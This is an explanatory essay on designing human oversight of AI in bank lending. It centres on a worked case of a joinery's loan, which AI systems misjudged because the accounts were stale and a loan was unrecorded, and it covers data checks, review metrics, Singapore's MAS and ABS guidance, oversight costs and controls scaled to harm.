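The joinery makes fitted kitchens and wants to borrow €200,000 over five years for a cutting machine. The owner uploads his latest signed accounts, which are 14 months old. Eight months ago he borrowed €40,000 from an online lender to repair the workshop roof. That loan is too recent to appear in the accounts, and the online lender doesn't report to the credit bureau. The owner also left it off the application form because he copied his list of debts from the accounts.

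The bank's main test is coverage, the cash a company generates in a year divided by its loan payments for that year. Coverage must be at least 1.2. The old accounts show €100,000 of cash. The joinery already pays the bank €24,000 a year on an earlier loan, and the new one would add €46,000, so coverage would be 100 ÷ 70, or 1.43. One AI system puts the risk of default within a year at 2%, below the bank's limit of 5%. Another drafts a credit paper that recommends lending the full amount.

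In fact, the joinery has lost a large customer and generated only €86,000 in the past 12 months. The online loan costs it €12,000 a year.

| Coverage | Online loan left out | Online loan included |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the old accounts, €100,000 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| Cash in the past 12 months, €86,000 | 1.23 | 1.05 |

If the bank corrects only one of the two faults, the joinery still passes. A team that looks for critical fields by changing them one at a time could therefore decide that neither fault matters.

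### From application to review

The bank checks the data before anyone sees the AI output. A program compares the age of the accounts with a 12-month limit. It also searches the joinery's current account for regular payments that match no recorded loan, and finds eight payments of €1,000 to a finance company. It can't determine whether these repay a loan or pay for a leased van.

The credit analyst then sees this notice above the draft:

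> The accounts are 14 months old. If yearly cash is now below €84,000, coverage is below the limit of 1.2. The current account shows monthly payments of €1,000 to a finance company, and these match no recorded loan. If they are loan repayments, coverage is 1.22.

She knows from her training how to follow this up. She phones the owner and asks what the payments are for and what else has changed since the accounts were prepared. He mentions the roof and the lost customer. To check the amounts, she asks for the loan contract and recent monthly figures from his accountant. She knows that two small problems can add up, so she recalculates coverage with both corrections and gets 1.05.

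She can hold the file for up to ten working days without asking anyone, which gives the documents time to arrive. She can also propose a smaller loan, which a senior colleague has to sign. They settle on €150,000. Payments on the new loan fall to €34,500, coverage rises to 1.22, and the owner buys a used machine. The case has taken 50 minutes of her time and six days of waiting.

| Step | What the bank records |
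|---|---|
| Application | The form, the accounts, their date and the time they arrived |
| Data check | Both faults and the version of the program that found them |
| First AI output | Risk of 2%, coverage of 1.43, the draft, the model versions and the documents used |
| Hold | Who held the file, when and why |
| Correction | Old and new values, the loan contract, the accountant's figures and who entered them |
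| Second AI output | Risk and coverage after the corrections |
| Decision | The amount, the reason and both employees' names |
| Review after six months | The new signed accounts, the payments received and any similar cases |

After the data owner corrects the record and the analyst enters the smaller loan, the software recommends approval and she accepts. The bank has to keep the first output as well as this second one, because otherwise she would appear to have agreed with the software all along.

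The later review covers other loans as well as this one. The signed accounts for the new year show €88,000 of cash, so the accountant's figures were close. A monitoring team searches for other customers who pay the same online lender and finds nine whose loans the bank had never recorded. The bank adds a question to its form: "Have you borrowed anything since the date of these accounts?"

### Removing one requirement at a time

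Without the data check, the analyst could still see the date on the accounts. She would probably ask for newer figures, get €86,000, calculate coverage of 1.23 and approve the full loan. Nobody would look for the online lender. The notice could even do harm, because it would contain no warning about other debts and she might conclude from this that there were none.

If the bank keeps the data check but drops the notice, the program finds both faults and records them in a database that only the data team reads. The analyst sees a coverage of 1.43 and a fluent draft. She has the power to hold the file but no reason to do so. Her training may make up for the missing notice if she habitually asks every borrower about recent loans and the owner remembers the loan and mentions it.

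Suppose instead that she has the notice and the training but can't put a file on hold. The software sends the paper to the credit committee at five o'clock, before the owner has found his contract. She can only write "possible unrecorded loan, coverage may be too low" in a comment field. If the committee reads only the recommendation, the joinery gets €200,000. The bank is then in an awkward position, because its own file shows that an employee raised the problem before the loan was paid out.

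An untrained analyst who has the notice and the authority can make a less obvious mistake. She gets the new cash figure, €86,000, which passes when she compares it with the €84,000 in the notice. She then confirms the online loan and sees that coverage is 1.22, which also passes. She approves €200,000 without checking how the two corrections together affect coverage. The bank could prevent this mistake without training by having the software recalculate coverage after each correction. Other mistakes, such as believing an owner who says that the payments are for a van, are harder to prevent through system design.

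The joinery borrows €50,000 too much in every version, but the bank's chance of finding out later differs. If the analyst lacks authority, an auditor can still find the analyst's comment, but if nobody checks the data, the file contains no trace of the online loan.

A rough calculation shows why strength in one requirement can't make up for a serious weakness in another. Suppose the data check finds 80% of such faults, the notice gets the analyst to look into 90% of those, she reaches the right conclusion in 85% of the cases she looks into, and she is able to act on 95% of her conclusions. The bank then corrects

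0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 58%

of the faults. If every hold needs a manager who is rarely available, so that she can act on only 20% of her conclusions, the figure drops to 12%. Perfect training would raise it to just 14%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out faults that someone catches by another route, but a bank can use the same method to decide what to improve first.

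### Measures for the whole arrangement

Planted errors test whether reviewers can catch mistakes. A bank could also report a few figures every quarter to show what happens with real files. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 small-business applications.

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data faults found before the decision | 45 | It also rises when the data get worse |
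| Data faults found after the decision | About 30, estimated from a sample | A small sample gives a wide range |
| Reviewers' changes that were right | 28 | Some can't be judged for years |
| Reviewers' changes that were wrong | 8 | Nobody learns whether a refused customer would have repaid |
| Analyst's time per file | 20 minutes | Managers may use it to discourage holds |
| Errors first reported by customers | 5 | Customers rarely report errors in their favour |

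The first two figures need to be read together. After the decisions, auditors compare 100 random files with outside evidence and find three faults that everyone missed, which suggests about 30 in 1,000 files. The bank therefore found about 60% of its data faults in time (45 of 75), though the sample is small and the true share could be between about 35% and 80%. If the bank reported only the 45, a manager couldn't tell whether that number was due to good checks or bad data.

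The bank should count reviewers' changes by comparing the first AI output with the final decision. A count of formal overrides would miss the change to the joinery's loan. The bank can judge that change without waiting five years for repayment, because the confirmed facts show that the original loan broke the bank's coverage rule. A change that rests on an analyst's opinion of the owner's plans takes much longer to judge.

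Time per file means little unless it is compared with results. Reviewing 1,000 files at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. Reviewers corrected 28 wrong decisions but changed 8 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 20. Each net correction therefore took nearly 17 hours, or about €1,000 at €60 an hour. The review is probably worth it if a typical wrong decision on a €200,000 loan costs more than that, but it would not be worth it for a €500 overdraft.

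Errors that customers report are the easiest to count but also the most one-sided. An applicant who is refused because of a wrong figure has a strong reason to complain. The joinery's owner would have had little reason to complain about being lent too much, at least until he couldn't repay it. Defaults have the opposite bias because they reveal errors only in loans that the bank granted, so a bank should look at both customer reports and defaults.

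### The Singapore toolkit and the banks' handbook

Guidance from Singapore's financial industry covers part of this list. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed the AI risk management toolkit that MAS released on 20 March 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*. It contains a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies.

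The law firm Linklaters lists the 17 considerations in the executive handbook, which include data management, testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, change records that keep a system traceable, and staff skills. The toolkit therefore includes much of what the four requirements cover. But the list describes what an institution should have in place, and a bank could have all of it without knowing how many wrong loans its analysts prevent.

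The case studies come from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. The Business Times reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, assesses how material each use of AI is, tracks all its models in a central repository and holds senior managers and the board accountable. The newspaper's one example of a DBS system is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that the bank introduced in phases with human oversight. CodeBuddy is a weak guide to lending, because a credit analyst can't test a loan the way a programmer can test code.

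The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) covers bank lending more directly. The association published it separately, four days after the toolkit, as Rajah & Tann Asia notes. It draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at banks including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan. It treats document summaries as high-risk when banks use them for decisions such as underwriting, so the joinery's draft paper would need strict controls.

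Two of the handbook's recommendations correspond to measures in the table. It advises banks to document what human reviewers do and the results, and to collect customer feedback and track problems over time. Its controls on human review don't include separate counts of right and wrong changes, or the time each case takes. A bank that follows the handbook would at least have the records it needs to count those changes.

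The Association of Banks in Singapore also suggests software that measures how closely a summary matches its source documents. The joinery's draft would have passed this check because it matched the old accounts perfectly. The association also suggests setting the temperature to zero to make summaries more reliable, but Han found that Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts that setting. Its handbook also advises banks not to use generative AI where they can't afford to do so responsibly, and that advice is more durable.

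### What human oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable costs of a banking customer-service AI agent, which are the costs that rise with every run. Use of the AI model accounts for another 20% to 25%. Fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the specialists who maintain the agent, are additional. McKinsey presents the oversight figure as its own analysis and doesn't explain how it arrived at it.

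Another example in the article allows a rough estimate of oversight's share of the total cost. One agent helps sign up 2,500 new customers a year for $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers added about $5,000, so each customer adds about $2, and $5,000 to $10,000 of the original cost is fixed. If oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost, it would cost about $3,500 to $3,750 for the first 2,500 customers, or between 23% and 38% of the total. The estimate is rough because it combines two examples and assumes that costs rise in a straight line.

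The total cost also matters more than the share spent on oversight. McKinsey estimates that AI agents can cut the cost of opening a bank account from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the work. On those figures, oversight could be a large part of a much lower total cost. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has an interest in low estimates.

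McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the cases when agents sign up bank customers. It recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review. Better data can reduce the need for review. Once the joinery's bank asks every applicant about recent loans, the analyst no longer has to work out what an unexplained payment of €1,000 is for.

### The case against reviewing individual decisions

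The burden would be easier to accept if review worked reliably. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green, who also wrote the loan experiment paper with Chen, argues that such policies create a false sense of security, make faulty systems look legitimate, and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms.

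This suggests that a bank should move money from reviewing individual files to testing systems before launch and auditing their results. Unlike a government agency, a bank loses its own money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to catch loans that are too generous but much less reason to catch wrongful refusals.

Much of the evidence from banks and experiments supports Green. Reviewers who have the same information as the software often miss its errors, and they can do more harm than good by rejecting correct outputs. If the joinery's analyst had spent her 20 minutes only reading the draft and checking it against the accounts, she would have confirmed a coverage of 1.43, and an auditor could have used the time better.

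His argument is weaker when the bank lacks a fact that someone outside it knows. An audit six months later might have found the online loan, but by then the joinery would have bought the machine. Testing wouldn't have helped either, because both AI systems worked correctly with the data they had.

Some missing facts can be collected without a person, though. The program found the suspicious payments, and the bank could have sent the owner an automatic message asking for an explanation. The lost customer is a better reason for the phone call, because the form had no field for it and it came up when the analyst asked an open question and listened to the answer. A chatbot could ask the same question, but a person would still have to judge whether the business was likely to replace that customer and what evidence to ask for.

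A bank can divide its review time between selected files and random audits. Instead of spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 files, its analysts could spend 40 minutes on each of the 250 that have a notice or involve a large amount. That would take half of the original 333 hours. Auditors could use the other half to check about 170 random files against outside evidence, at an hour each. These would have to include files without a notice, because the data check can miss problems such as an unrecorded loan that a customer with recent accounts repays from an account at another bank.

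### Matching controls to harm, reversibility and volume

The Singapore handbook advises banks to decide based on the risk whether to check every output or only a sample. Wei You Pan of MongoDB, writing in The Business Times, suggests looking at the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action can be undone and how uncertain the case is. MAS adds how much autonomy the bank gives the AI, according to The Straits Times.

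The following table is one way to apply this.

| Use of AI | Harm from one error | Can the bank undo it? | Volume | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | Small | Yes | High | Basic rules and an occasional sample |
| Monthly account fee | A few euros | Yes, with a refund | Very high | Tests before launch, automatic monitoring and an easy way to complain |
| €500 overdraft | Small for the bank, sometimes serious for the customer | Partly | High | Tests, audits of refusals and a person to appeal to |
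| €200,000 business loan | Large | Hardly, once the money is spent | Low | Data checks on every file, review of flagged and large cases, random audits |
| Payment by an AI agent to a new account | Up to the full amount | Rarely | Varies | A hard limit, and a hold until an employee has checked the account |

Reversibility mainly affects when the bank should check. The bank can refund a wrong fee next month, so it can audit fees afterwards, but somebody has to check a payment to a new account before the money leaves.

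High volume makes small errors expensive. A wrong fee of €20 comes to €2 million across 100,000 customers. No bank could afford to have an employee review each of those fees, but one good test before launch could catch them all. Employees are more useful when there are few cases, a lot is at stake in each, and a phone call could reveal new information.

The bank also has to consider who is harmed. Refusing a €500 overdraft costs the bank almost nothing, but the customer may miss a rent payment. If the bank scaled its controls only to its own losses, it would hardly check refusals.

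Classifications also go out of date. The joinery's AI-drafted paper goes to people who can still change the amount. If the bank later lets an agent pay out small-business loans as soon as the draft is finished, an error that the analyst could previously have corrected may be impossible to undo, even though the model and the data haven't changed.
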